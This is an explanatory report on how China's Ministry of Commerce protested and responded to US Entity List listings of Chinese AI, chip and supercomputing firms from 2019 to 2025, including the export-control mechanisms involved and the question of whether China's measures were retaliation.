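# How China's Ministry of Commerce has responded to US Entity List additions of Chinese AI firms

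## The two countries' lists and the first protests, 2019 to 2024

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the Entity List, a list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals. Nobody may supply them with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules without a licence, which the department usually refuses. Since 2019 BIS has added many of the Chinese organisations that matter most to artificial intelligence, including supercomputer makers, developers of face and speech recognition, and designers of AI chips. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which speaks for the country on trade and runs its export controls, protests each major round and usually promises "necessary measures". China sometimes restricts American firms within days, but it is often unclear whether it is responding to the listings, since MOFCOM tends to give a different reason.

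### How the Entity List works

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members are officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (2024), a majority can add a name, but removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely. To add a party, the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so, according to the standard wording repeated in the bureau's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025).

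A listing binds the company's suppliers. Anyone who wants to send the company an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, and most exceptions to this requirement are unavailable. The requirement also covers re-exports from third countries and transfers inside China. For the AI chip firms it listed in 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for every item under the rules and set a "presumption of denial" for applications. It also had to name ten companies in the chip designer Cambricon's group individually. The restrictions did not extend to firms at least half owned by listed ones until BIS (2025) issued its affiliates rule in September 2025, which it suspended that November.

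These controls leave a gap, because much of the hardware that Chinese AI developers want is made outside the United States. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) addressed it by adding a "footnote 4" designation to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They included the AI developers SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, the supercomputer maker Sugon and seven national supercomputing centres. BIS explained that ordinary export controls would miss many supercomputer parts because they use American technology but are made elsewhere.

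Footnote 4 catches a foreign-made item when two conditions hold, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lays out in a table:

1. The item is the direct product of certain US technology or software for electronics, computing or telecommunications, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product.
2. The seller knows that a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into (or help to make) something that such a company produces, buys or orders.

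If a foundry in Taiwan makes a processor to Cambricon's design on machines that derive from the specified American technology, it needs a US licence to deliver the chip, even if the chip never enters the United States. For a chip designer without its own factory, this requirement can do much more harm than losing American suppliers.

### What MOFCOM can do in return

The easiest response is a spokesperson's statement, which MOFCOM usually issues in answer to a reporter's question. It needs no legal basis and has no legal effect. MOFCOM's other responses have legal effects, and they differ in whom they affect and how quickly.

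The Unreliable Entity List looks most like a counterpart to the American list. MOFCOM announced it on 31 May 2019, according to *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List* (Tang, 2020), but did not publish the rules until 19 September 2020. Under MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), which rest on the Foreign Trade Law and the National Security Law, a foreign firm can be listed for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or for cutting off or discriminating against a Chinese business in breach of normal market principles and causing it serious damage. A group of central government departments, with its office at MOFCOM, decides which firms to list. It can investigate and hear the firm's defence first, or list the firm directly if it considers the facts clear. Penalties include bans on trade with China and investment there, entry bans, loss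 of work permits and fines. The group can also set a deadline for the firm to correct its conduct, and must remove the firm from the list if it meets the deadline and undoes the consequences.

China has used the list for purposes unrelated to chips. In notices from January 2025, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the group barred US companies from all trade with China and from new investment there because of arms sales to Taiwan. The notices add the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to the legal basis and cite the article that lets the group skip an investigation.

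MOFCOM's export control list names foreign parties that may not receive Chinese dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its legal basis is the Export Control Law and the Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that exporters must halt even shipments already under way, and that people in third countries may not pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin. The effect on an American firm depends on what it was buying from China, and may be large for a maker of drones or magnets but unnoticeable for a software company.

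Under the same export control law, MOFCOM can ban exports of particular minerals to an entire country. Such a ban affects every buyer there, including firms not involved in the dispute.

Trade investigations are slower. Normally a Chinese industry complains that foreign rivals are dumping goods or receiving subsidies, and MOFCOM investigates under Chinese trade-remedy regulations and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. In one case that Geopolitechs translated, MOFCOM opened an anti-dumping investigation into an engineering plastic in May 2024 and issued a preliminary ruling eight months later, in January 2025, with a margin of 74.9 percent for American producers. MOFCOM can open an investigation at a politically convenient moment, but the dispute may have moved on to other issues by the time duties are imposed.

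### When a measure counts as retaliation

The two governments restrict each other's companies so often that almost any Chinese measure comes shortly after some American one, so timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. Under a stricter test, a measure is declared retaliation only if MOFCOM itself says it responds to a particular US act. Without such a statement, the measure is treated only as having come after the US act, whatever its real motive.

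When MOFCOM put ten US firms on its export control list in June 2026, its spokesperson said the move was partly "in response to" Washington's expansion of a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies. But the spokesperson mentioned no American act when MOFCOM added three US firms in September 2025, citing national security and non-proliferation instead (MOFCOM, 2025). MOFCOM has also cited the conduct of a country other than the United States. Its explanation of tighter controls on exports to Japan began with the Japanese leader's remarks about Taiwan (MOFCOM, 2026).

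In the June 2026 case, the formal announcement, as Xinhua reported it, gave only security and non-proliferation as reasons. The link to the US act appeared in the spokesperson's separate remarks. Since MOFCOM gave both explanations, the security wording alone does not show whether a measure is retaliatory. Evidence of retaliation has to be sought in the spokesperson's remarks, which may name a specific act.

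### A typical protest: December 2022

On 15 December 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced 36 additions to the Entity List. Its *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) describes 21 of them as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips that belong to, or have close ties with, government organisations supporting China's military and defence industry. These 21, which include ten Cambricon companies, also received footnote 4. The full rule in the Federal Register (2022) gives varied reasons for the other listings. Seven had ties to work such as hypersonic weapons and missile design. BIS listed the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory because it might divert goods to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. It listed a surveillance company over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

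MOFCOM replied on 16 December, the day the rule took effect. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *China opposes US placing 36 Chinese entities on export controls 'entity list'* (2022) contains all the standard parts:

- Opposition: China "firmly opposes" the listings.
- The charge: the US has overstretched the concept of national security, abused export controls and used state power against Chinese companies, which amounts to economic bullying.
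- The harm: the listings disrupt normal business between Chinese and American firms, undermine market rules and the international trading order, and threaten the stability of global supply chains.
- The demand: the US should stop at once and return to the rules of the WTO.
- The pledge: China will take "necessary measures" to protect the rights and interests of its companies and institutions.

In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson did not name Cambricon or any other company, or address the allegation that these firms help the Chinese military. The spokesperson instead disputed whether the US may use export controls this way at all. The pledge included no date or specific measure, so no later event could show that MOFCOM had broken it, and almost any later restriction could be presented as fulfilling it.

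Unusually for a protest, MOFCOM's statement also included praise for a US concession. BIS had removed 25 Chinese organisations from its Unverified List that same day, after inspections that the Chinese government helped to arrange. The Unverified List is a milder list for parties whose credentials BIS has been unable to check. MOFCOM welcomed the removals as evidence that the two sides could settle specific concerns by talking.

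The December 2022 text is mostly boilerplate that also appears in other protests. In December 2020 MOFCOM objected to 59 listings with the same charge of stretching national security, and China Daily's *US move to blacklist 59 Chinese companies firmly opposed* (2020) already includes the pledge of "necessary measures". In May 2024, after 37 more listings, China Daily reported that the spokesperson dismissed the US's military and Russia-related grounds as "excuses" and again alleged harm to companies and supply chains. The pledge is the part MOFCOM is most likely to omit. When the US listed the state oil company CNOOC in January 2021, in the last week of the first Trump administration, MOFCOM made the usual charge, alleged the usual harm and urged the US to correct its mistakes, but promised nothing. Because the phrase "necessary measures" doesn't appear every time, its presence is a slightly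 better signal than it would be otherwise.

### The rounds from 2019 to 2023

The United States began listing AI-related Chinese firms in earnest in May 2019 with Huawei, a telecommunications company that also designs AI chips. MOFCOM announced an Unreliable Entity List the same month. The second ground for listing in the eventual rules, cutting off a Chinese business against normal market principles, fits an American supplier that drops Huawei on Washington's orders. Such a supplier would face punishment from China for obeying the US government. When the rules appeared in September 2020, the law firm Paul Hastings noted that the Chinese government had not yet put any company on the list.

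In June 2019 BIS added five organisations, including Sugon, to the Entity List for their work on exascale supercomputers (which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second) and their ties to military users. It had already listed China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres in 2015 because it believed their machines were being used for nuclear weapons work.

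In October 2019, BIS listed SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek for a different reason, the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Three years later, it gave all four companies footnote 4 designations in a rule that treated surveillance and military modernisation as parts of the same problem.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added seven more supercomputing centres and chip designers to the Entity List in April 2021, including the processor designer Phytium. The Bureau said computing facilities like theirs help engineers design stealth technology, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons.

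The October 2022 rule that introduced footnote 4 made existing Entity List designations much harsher and came with broad new controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, but it added no names to the list. MOFCOM objected three days after BIS issued it. Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022) reports that an official argued the measures hurt American exporters as well as Chinese companies. MOFCOM also complained about the addition of 31 Chinese names to the Unverified List, from which BIS removed 25 names that December.

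In 2023 BIS turned to companies that build machines for training AI models and to potential rivals of Nvidia. In March it listed Inspur Group, a large server maker. In October, when it also tightened the chip controls, it added 13 companies and subsidiaries involved in AI development, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. They included Biren and Moore Threads, which design graphics processors of the kind AI developers use. According to the same summary, foundries anywhere in the world could no longer freely send chips to the listed parties.

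### December 2024: 140 listings and a minerals ban

By late 2024 MOFCOM was protesting expected restrictions before BIS had published anything. On 28 November a reporter asked about a US Chamber of Commerce email predicting that as many as 200 Chinese chip companies might soon go on a trade restriction list. In reply, MOFCOM (2024) accused the US of overstretching national security.

The round itself came on 2 December. BIS added 140 names and changed 14 existing entries, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, and said it aimed to impair China's ability to make the advanced chips that AI needs. It also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and memory chips. MOFCOM protested that night. According to *China slams US tighter chip export controls* (Zhong, 2024), it counted 136 Chinese additions and accused the US of "long-arm jurisdiction" by disrupting trade between China and third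 countries.

The next day MOFCOM banned the export of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, MOFCOM would "in principle" refuse to let these metals and superhard materials go to the US, and would check more strictly who was buying graphite and why. It prohibited all dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. Anyone in any country who passed the restricted goods on to an American buyer would face legal liability. This clause reached into third countries in much the same way as the measures MOFCOM had condemned the night before.

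Chipmakers use gallium in advanced semiconductors, and germanium goes into optical fibre and solar cells. China supplies the vast majority of the world's gallium and about three-fifths of its germanium, according to figures that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attributed to the US Geological Survey. On 9 November 2025, MOFCOM suspended the minerals ban until 27 November 2026. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the suspension as a revocation.

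In its notice, MOFCOM justified the ban on grounds of national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation. Its spokesperson went further, complaining that "in recent years" the US had abused export controls and put a number of Chinese companies on sanctions lists (CGTN, *China tightens control over exports of dual-use items to U.S*, 2024). This comes close to naming the Entity List as a cause, but the spokesperson was describing years of American policy and did not mention the 2 December listings or say that the ban was a response to them. The ban was therefore not declared retaliation, if that requires MOFCOM to name the act it is retaliating against.

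Chinese experts told Global Times that China's restrictions on critical mineral exports were a countermeasure to the US chip controls. *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes them as the first that China imposed in direct response to restrictions on advanced technology, and the first aimed only at the US.

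China had already been tightening controls on these materials. S&P Global (2025) dates the controls on gallium, germanium and graphite to the second half of 2023, and those on antimony to September 2024. Morrison Foerster's *China's New Export Control Framework* notes that new regulations on dual-use exports took effect on 1 December 2024, so MOFCOM had a new legal tool two days before it used it. This history explains how MOFCOM could act so quickly, but not why it singled out the United States or chose that particular day.

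In *Ministry of Commerce holds Regular Press Conference (December 5, 2024)* (2024), MOFCOM's spokesperson responded to a question about American criticism by calling the ban "a reasonable measure" to protect China's own security. Answering a separate question about American chips, the spokesperson condemned the new US semiconductor controls and promised that China "will take necessary measures". MOFCOM was therefore still describing its reply to those controls in the future tense two days after the ban. The ban was still very probably a response to the US measures, but the US had issued listings, equipment controls and memory-chip controls on the same day, and MOFCOM's public statements don't show how much of the response was about the listings.

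## January and March 2025: Zhipu AI, Sophgo, and the Inspur and Sugon subsidiaries

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Joe Biden left office, BIS announced two rules that put 25 Chinese entities and two in Singapore on the Entity List. Both rules took effect the next day.

One rule covered 11 Chinese entities. Ten were Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and companies linked to it. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS justified listing these ten in essentially one sentence, saying that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It gave no example of a military customer or project. BIS said the eleventh, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan, was helping to develop lithography technology, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, for factories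 whose advanced chips would go to military users.

BIS used the same rule to remove three Indian organisations from the list. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, presented the additions and removals together as showing that helping China's military has consequences, while working with the United States brings "incentives" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security*, 2025).

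The other rule covered 14 Chinese and two Singaporean entities, many of them part of Sophgo, a chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining equipment supplier Bitmain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave fuller reasons for this rule. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), it accused all 16 of supporting the development of advanced computing chips that further China's advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. It also said they supply Chinese public security bodies and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei".

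The worry about Huawei began with a chip inside its Ascend 910B AI processor. The chip matched one that Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. In October 2024 Sophgo denied ever having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The next month, the US government ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced chips. BIS did not mention the TSMC chip when it explained the listings, and a "risk of diversion" is a weaker allegation than saying that Sophgo passed the chip on.

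BIS also targeted the same supply route by restricting chip manufacturers. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (BIS, 2025) describes new controls that require a foundry to get a licence to export certain advanced chips unless an approved designer vouches for their performance or a qualifying manufacturer or packager verifies their transistor count.

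Sophgo received a footnote 4 designation, so TSMC needs a US licence to make its chips even in Taiwan. Zhipu's entries in the rule do not include that designation, although *Zhipu AI*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, reported that the company had received it. Zhipu's listing therefore meant that suppliers needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, to send it items covered by ordinary US export rules. Earlier bans on exporting advanced AI chips to China had already limited its access to Nvidia's best hardware, as Bloomberg (2025) noted.

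Late the same day, Zhipu said in a statement translated by Geopolitechs that the decision "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business because it had mastered the core technology of large models from end to end. It described the models it had developed since 2020 and promised to keep competing globally, but said nothing specific about the alleged military work. Zhipu had just raised about $410 million and had good reason to reassure its investors, so its forecast is weak evidence about the damage. The existing chip bans, rather than Zhipu's claimed mastery of the technology, make the forecast somewhat more believable.

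### MOFCOM's statement of 15 January

MOFCOM issued a statement on the same Wednesday. Global Times posted its report, *MOFCOM blasts Biden admin's last-minute trade restrictions* (2025), at 11:16 pm Beijing time, which was mid-morning in Washington on the day of the BIS announcement, so MOFCOM may well have drafted the statement before the two rules were public.

The spokesperson objected to several US measures: tighter semiconductor controls, restrictions on Chinese software and hardware in connected cars, a security review of drones, and the addition of Chinese entities to a list of "notorious markets" (places that Washington accuses of piracy and counterfeiting). The spokesperson did not name Zhipu or Sophgo, and only a general remark about sanctions on Chinese companies could refer to them. MOFCOM appears to have issued no separate statement about either firm, in Chinese or in English.

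MOFCOM had responded individually to other US measures that month. On 7 January it protested against the listing of 11 Chinese firms on what it called "so-called military-related grounds" (Xinhua's *China opposes addition of 11 firms in U.S. 'entity list'*, 2025). These firms, which included Peng Cheng Laboratory and several optics institutes, are separate from the 11 entities in the Zhipu rule. BIS had listed them on 6 January (the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). On 13 January MOFCOM responded separately to Biden's new worldwide controls on AI chips and model parameters, objecting that they obstruct third parties' normal trade with China (Xinhua's *Ministry*, 2025). The Zhipu listing, the best known of the month, got less individual attention from MOFCOM than the optics and electronics organisations had a week earlier, perhaps because the broad statement of 15 January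 made a further protest seem unnecessary.

MOFCOM's pledge also changed. On 7 January it had promised "necessary measures" to protect the rights and interests of Chinese entities, which is the usual form. On 15 January it promised measures to protect China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", in the translation by Geopolitechs. The word "necessary" appears in the English version in *Ministry slams latest US trade restrictions* (Wang, 2025) but not in the Global Times or Geopolitechs versions, so readers should not infer much from it. All three versions show the shift from protecting companies to protecting the state.

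The Chinese government used nearly identical words to open the notices that put American firms on the Unreliable Entity List that week. The match is weak evidence that the statement was announcing those listings, because officials constantly use the phrase "sovereignty, security and development interests", and protecting those interests is a standard ground for listing under the 2020 provisions.

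### Did China's actions of 14 to 16 January answer the AI listings?

On 14 January, the day before BIS announced the AI listings, China put seven US companies on its Unreliable Entity List, including the weapons maker Anduril Industries. It added four more on 15 January, including AEVEX Aerospace. Besides the usual trade and investment bans, it barred the 11 firms' senior managers from entering the country. In Geopolitechs' translation, the only reason the notices give for the 11 listings is the companies' participation in arms sales to Taiwan.

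The dates nearly rule out the action against the first seven firms as a response to the AI listings. MOFCOM could in principle have heard of those listings in advance, as it had heard rumours of the December 2024 round, but there is no sign that it did. The action against the four firms on 15 January is harder to rule out on timing alone. However, the notice about them is the next in the series and has the same wording, penalties and reason, so it appears to be the second part of a single action.

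On 16 January MOFCOM made several further announcements, all in answer to reporters' questions. One concerned PVH, an American clothing group that it had been investigating under the Unreliable Entity List rules since 24 September 2024. MOFCOM said it had made a preliminary finding of improper conduct involving Xinjiang and planned to meet the company again. The investigation began before the Zhipu and Sophgo listings and concerned an unrelated subject, so it cannot have started as a response to them, although MOFCOM could choose when to publicise its progress.

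The outcome of the case suggests that such choices matter. MOFCOM listed the clothing group PVH and a gene-sequencing company on 4 February, and on the same day imposed export controls on items related to tungsten and four other metals. *中国反制裁及出口管制相关清单措施概述* (2025), by the law firm Han Kun, describes both steps but does not name PVH. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2025), counts the early February listings among China's retaliation for new US tariffs. The penalty from a Biden-era investigation thus came just when China wanted something to use in a different dispute.

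Another of the 16 January answers was about chips. It is the most likely of the week's actions to have been a reply to American chip policy. A reporter asked about calls for an investigation into American mature-node chips, which are older types used in products such as cars and appliances. MOFCOM replied that Chinese chipmakers' concerns were valid and that they had the right to request an investigation, but it did not open one. It complained that Biden's subsidies let American firms sell these chips cheaply in China, an objection to the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, not to the Entity List. MOFCOM also said it would add more "strategic resources" to its export controls when the time was right, without naming any.

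Geopolitechs presents all of these steps as countermeasures to the Biden administration's final burst of sanctions. That is plausible as a description of the whole week, since MOFCOM does not usually make so many announcements against American interests in three days, and its broad statement of 15 January came in the middle of them. But nobody at MOFCOM linked any of the steps to the listing of Zhipu or Sophgo, so none of them meets the test for declared retaliation.

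### The listings of 25 March

The Trump administration continued the listings. On 25 March 2025 BIS announced that it was adding 80 entities in China, Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The two rules published on 28 March contain 82 entries (12 in one and 70 in the other) because BIS listed one man and his trading company under both China and Iran. Fifty-three of the entries are under China.

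Most of the round had little to do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) that 27 Chinese entities had sought American goods to support military modernisation, including work on hypersonic weapons, and that seven had done so for quantum technology. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that two of the seven had supplied dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum computers, to Chinese parties on the Entity List and to defence-related bodies. Other listings concerned Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes, Iranian drones and a South African flying academy's training of Chinese military forces.

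The AI and supercomputing listings were in the shorter rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) of March. All 12 entities received footnote 4. They fall into three groups:

- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology.** BIS said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes, and had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation.
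- **Six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, five in China and one in Taiwan.** BIS said they had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by seeking American items for government or military projects.
- **Henan Dingxin, Nettrix, Suma Technology and Suma-USI Electronics.** BIS said they had helped to develop exascale supercomputers and had provided significant manufacturing capabilities to Sugon, which it had listed in 2019.

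BIS set a presumption of denial for licence applications involving BAAI and the entity listed with it, and a stricter "policy of denial" for those involving the Inspur and Sugon groups.

In March 2025, BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List by name, making clear that export restrictions applied to them. When BIS listed their parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023, the affiliates rule did not yet exist, and people in the chip industry were trying to work out whether they had to stop supplying Inspur's subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. Reuters could not establish whether Nvidia and AMD had continued supplying them.

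BAAI responded differently from Zhipu. It told Global Times that it was "shocked" at the listing of a private, non-profit research organisation, called the decision groundless and asked the US government to withdraw it. It also said that it shares its research openly. This does not rebut the charge, since a military laboratory can use openly published models as easily as anyone else can.

### Two ministries, two tones

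China's Foreign Ministry and MOFCOM both protested on 26 March. A reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the listings and possible countermeasures, but Guo announced no countermeasures. He called the US move "typical hegemonism", an illegal unilateral sanction and a serious violation of international law, and told the US to stop stretching the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities* (2025).

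MOFCOM's response was milder. According to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. addition of Chinese entities to export control list* (2025), its spokesperson said China "firmly opposes" the listings and accused the US of suppressing foreign entities and depriving other countries of their right to development. MOFCOM also repeated its usual allegations of harm to companies and supply chains, and complained that the listings were "not conducive to creating an atmosphere" for solving problems through dialogue and cooperation, as quoted in MLex's *China vows to protect its entities' rights against US export restrictions* (2025). In the published English accounts, it did not repeat its customary charge about national security or make any claim about international law. Both ministries ended by promising "necessary measures" to protect Chinese entities.

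MOFCOM had a practical reason to talk about atmosphere. *US blacklisting of more Chinese firms threatens global supply chains* (Zhong, 2025) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a video call with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, on the same Wednesday, at the American side's request. He raised the tariffs that Washington had imposed over fentanyl, an American trade investigation and the "reciprocal" tariffs that Trump was about to announce. Zhong does not mention the Entity List among the topics. It looks as though Beijing was then much more worried about tariffs, and that MOFCOM, which had to keep the trade talks going, left the harsher language to the foreign ministry. However, this inference relies on one day's statements, and the two ministries often differ in tone anyway.

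### The Chinese listings of 4 April

On the evening of 4 April, nine days after the two protests, China restricted 27 American entities. MOFCOM put 16 on its export control list under *The Ministry of Commerce Announcement No. 21 of 2025*, and another 11 went on the Unreliable Entity List. This could look like China keeping its promise of 26 March.

MOFCOM gave other reasons for the listings. In *The Spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce responded to a reporter's question* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2025), its spokesperson said it had listed the 16 to safeguard national security and meet obligations such as non-proliferation, because their activities might endanger China's security and interests. In a separate answer on the 11, the spokesperson accused the drone makers Skydio and BRINC Drones and nine other companies of military and technological cooperation with Taiwan (China's Ministry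 of Commerce, 2025). The spokesperson also repeated an assurance from January that China uses the Unreliable Entity List cautiously and against only "a very small number" of foreign firms. MOFCOM did not mention the Entity List, Inspur, BAAI or any other listed Chinese company in either answer.

MOFCOM mentioned neither the March listings nor the US tariffs, but its silence does not rule out the tariffs as a cause. On 2 April President Trump had announced a "reciprocal" tariff of 34 percent on Chinese goods, which took that year's new US tariffs on China to 54 percent. On 4 April China responded with a tariff of exactly 34 percent on all American goods, as Fortune (2025) reported. Several ministries announced it simultaneously, on a Friday evening during a public holiday, together with China's two sets of listings, controls on seven rare earths, an anti-dumping investigation into X-ray tubes,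 import bans on some American poultry and sorghum, and an antitrust investigation of DuPont's Chinese business, according to Gulf News' *Restricted*. The American public radio station Michigan Public (2025) counted the restrictions on US companies among the tariff countermeasures. It seems unlikely that ministries would coordinate all of this on a holiday evening to answer an Entity List round from the previous week.

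The timing of China's other listings also suggests that it was responding to tariffs. China had added American firms to both lists in response to the tariff rounds of February and early March, before the US made its March Entity List additions. On 9 April, as the tariff fight escalated, it added 12 more to the export control list and six to the Unreliable Entity List (Global Times' *China adds 12 US entities to export control list*). Four of those six, including the defence contractor Sierra Nevada Corporation, were among the 16 firms China had already restricted on 4 April, and the only obvious change in the five days between was in the tariffs.

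The choice of targets is weaker evidence of the cause. According to Resources Review, 15 of the 16 entities on the export control list were defence and aerospace companies. The other was the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that has campaigned for the US economy to decouple from China. A pressure group probably buys few dual-use goods from China, so that listing was largely symbolic, and it fits a dispute over trade better than one over supercomputers. None of the 27 targets is a chipmaker, but China had good reason to spare American chip companies even if it was responding to the Entity List, because its own industry needs their products.

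The March listings may have added to the irritation in Beijing, and MOFCOM's statements do not rule that out. But the listings explain only the nine-day interval, while the tariffs explain the date, the rest of the package and the further listings on 9 April. The bans on the 11 firms lasted until 14 May, when MOFCOM suspended them for 90 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). China did not identify any action as the "necessary measures" it had promised on behalf of Inspur and BAAI.

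## September and October 2025: chip firms, the affiliates rule and the truce

On 12 September 2025, two days before American and Chinese negotiators were due to meet in Spain, BIS added 32 entries to the Entity List, 23 of them under China. The entries cover slightly fewer than 32 organisations, because BIS listed some under more than one country.

Seven of the Chinese entries are chip companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed together, among them Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology. BIS said the seven had bought or tried to buy American goods to support China's military modernisation, and that they directly supplied the country's military and security services. BIS also gave Shanghai Fudan and Sino IC a footnote 4 designation, which restricts their use of foreign foundries, because they help produce high-performance chips for uses that include AI.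 It also said Shanghai Fudan had supplied technology to Russian military users.

Two other companies had acquired American chipmaking equipment for units of the Chinese foundry SMIC, which were already on the list. The remaining Chinese entries were engineering software and biotechnology companies, a research institute with links to China's high-altitude balloon programme, and logistics firms that BIS accused of diverting goods to buyers such as Iran's military.

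MOFCOM's reply contained the usual elements, including the pledge of "necessary measures", but was more specific than the protest of December 2022. It named the sectors that the US had hit (semiconductors, biotechnology, aerospace, trade and logistics), noted that talks would start in Spain on 14 September, and asked what the US intended by sanctioning Chinese companies "at this moment".

The question implies that Washington was seeking leverage in the talks. In March MOFCOM had also linked a round of listings to negotiations, but it said only that the listings did not help the atmosphere. In September it came close to accusing Washington of bad faith, but it did not threaten to stay away from the talks, and it again did not answer the allegations against the companies.

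### Two chip investigations and six more American firms

On 13 September MOFCOM opened two investigations into the American chip sector. One was an anti-dumping case against analogue chips, fairly simple components that handle signals and power. Fortune's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025) notes that Texas Instruments and Analog Devices sell such chips. MOFCOM said that imports of the chips under investigation rose 37 percent between 2022 and 2024 while their prices fell 52 percent, hurting Chinese producers.

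The 12 September listings cannot have produced this case, because MOFCOM received the petition from the Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association on 23 July, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025), and had invited a complaint of roughly this kind in January. But MOFCOM did not have to open the case on the Saturday before trade talks. It also began its explanation with a complaint unrelated to dumping, that the US had "recently" abused export controls to suppress China's chip products and AI industry.

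MOFCOM opened the other, more unusual investigation under the Foreign Trade Law to examine whether American policy discriminates against China's chip industry. According to Yicai Global's *China Launches Probes of US Chip Sector*, the measures in question include tariffs imposed since 2018, and restrictions since 2022 on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and on Americans who work in the Chinese industry. MOFCOM said these policies held back Chinese development in "advanced computing chips and artificial intelligence", and that China would take "corresponding measures" depending on the circumstances. It mentioned no petition from industry.

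With this investigation, MOFCOM openly targeted US chip controls, which it had not done in January or April. It still did not name the listings of 12 September, and it complained about policies going back seven years, so the investigation was not declared retaliation for that round. The timing probably had as much to do with the talks as with Shanghai Fudan. An investigation is useful in negotiations because it lets a government threaten penalties without imposing any, and the government can drop it in exchange for a concession.

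On 25 September, 13 days after the US listings, MOFCOM restricted six American firms. Baird Maritime's *Huntington Ingalls, other US companies added to Chinese Commerce Ministry's export control* (2025) names the three on the export control list as the warship builder Huntington Ingalls Industries, Planate Management Group and Global Dimensions. MOFCOM gave only its standard grounds for these. It put Saronic Technologies, Aerkomm and Oceaneering International on the Unreliable Entity List, saying they had engaged in military and technical collaboration with Taiwan. Only the timing suggests a link to the Entity List, and China had been listing firms over Taiwan all year.

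### The affiliates rule of 29 September

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended Entity List restrictions, from 29 September, to any foreign company in which listed parties together held 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. Before then, BIS had to name legally separate subsidiaries one by one, as it did with Inspur's in March, and listed companies could keep setting up new firms to buy on their behalf.

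BIS illustrated the rule with four companies. A and B are on the Entity List, while C and D are not.

1. A owns 35 percent of C and B owns 15 percent. Neither has half of C alone, but together they do, so the restrictions apply to C.
2. Suppliers to A need a licence for everything under US export rules, with a presumption of denial. Suppliers to B need one only for goods on the US control list, and BIS decides case by case. C gets A's stricter terms, and would get them even if the two stakes were swapped.
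3. C owns 50 percent of D. C now counts as a restricted owner, so the restrictions apply to D as well.

A and B's combined interest in D is only 25 percent (half of their 50 percent in C). The restriction still applies in full at each level of a chain of half-owned companies, even though the original owners' share shrinks. Footnote 4 status also passes down the chain, even if only one of the owners has it, so a half-owned subsidiary of Cambricon or Sugon would have the same trouble with foreign foundries as its parent.

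The rule made exporters responsible for tracing their customers' ownership. An exporter that could not establish who owned a customer had to resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception before shipping, and BIS could penalise mistakes, even those made in good faith.

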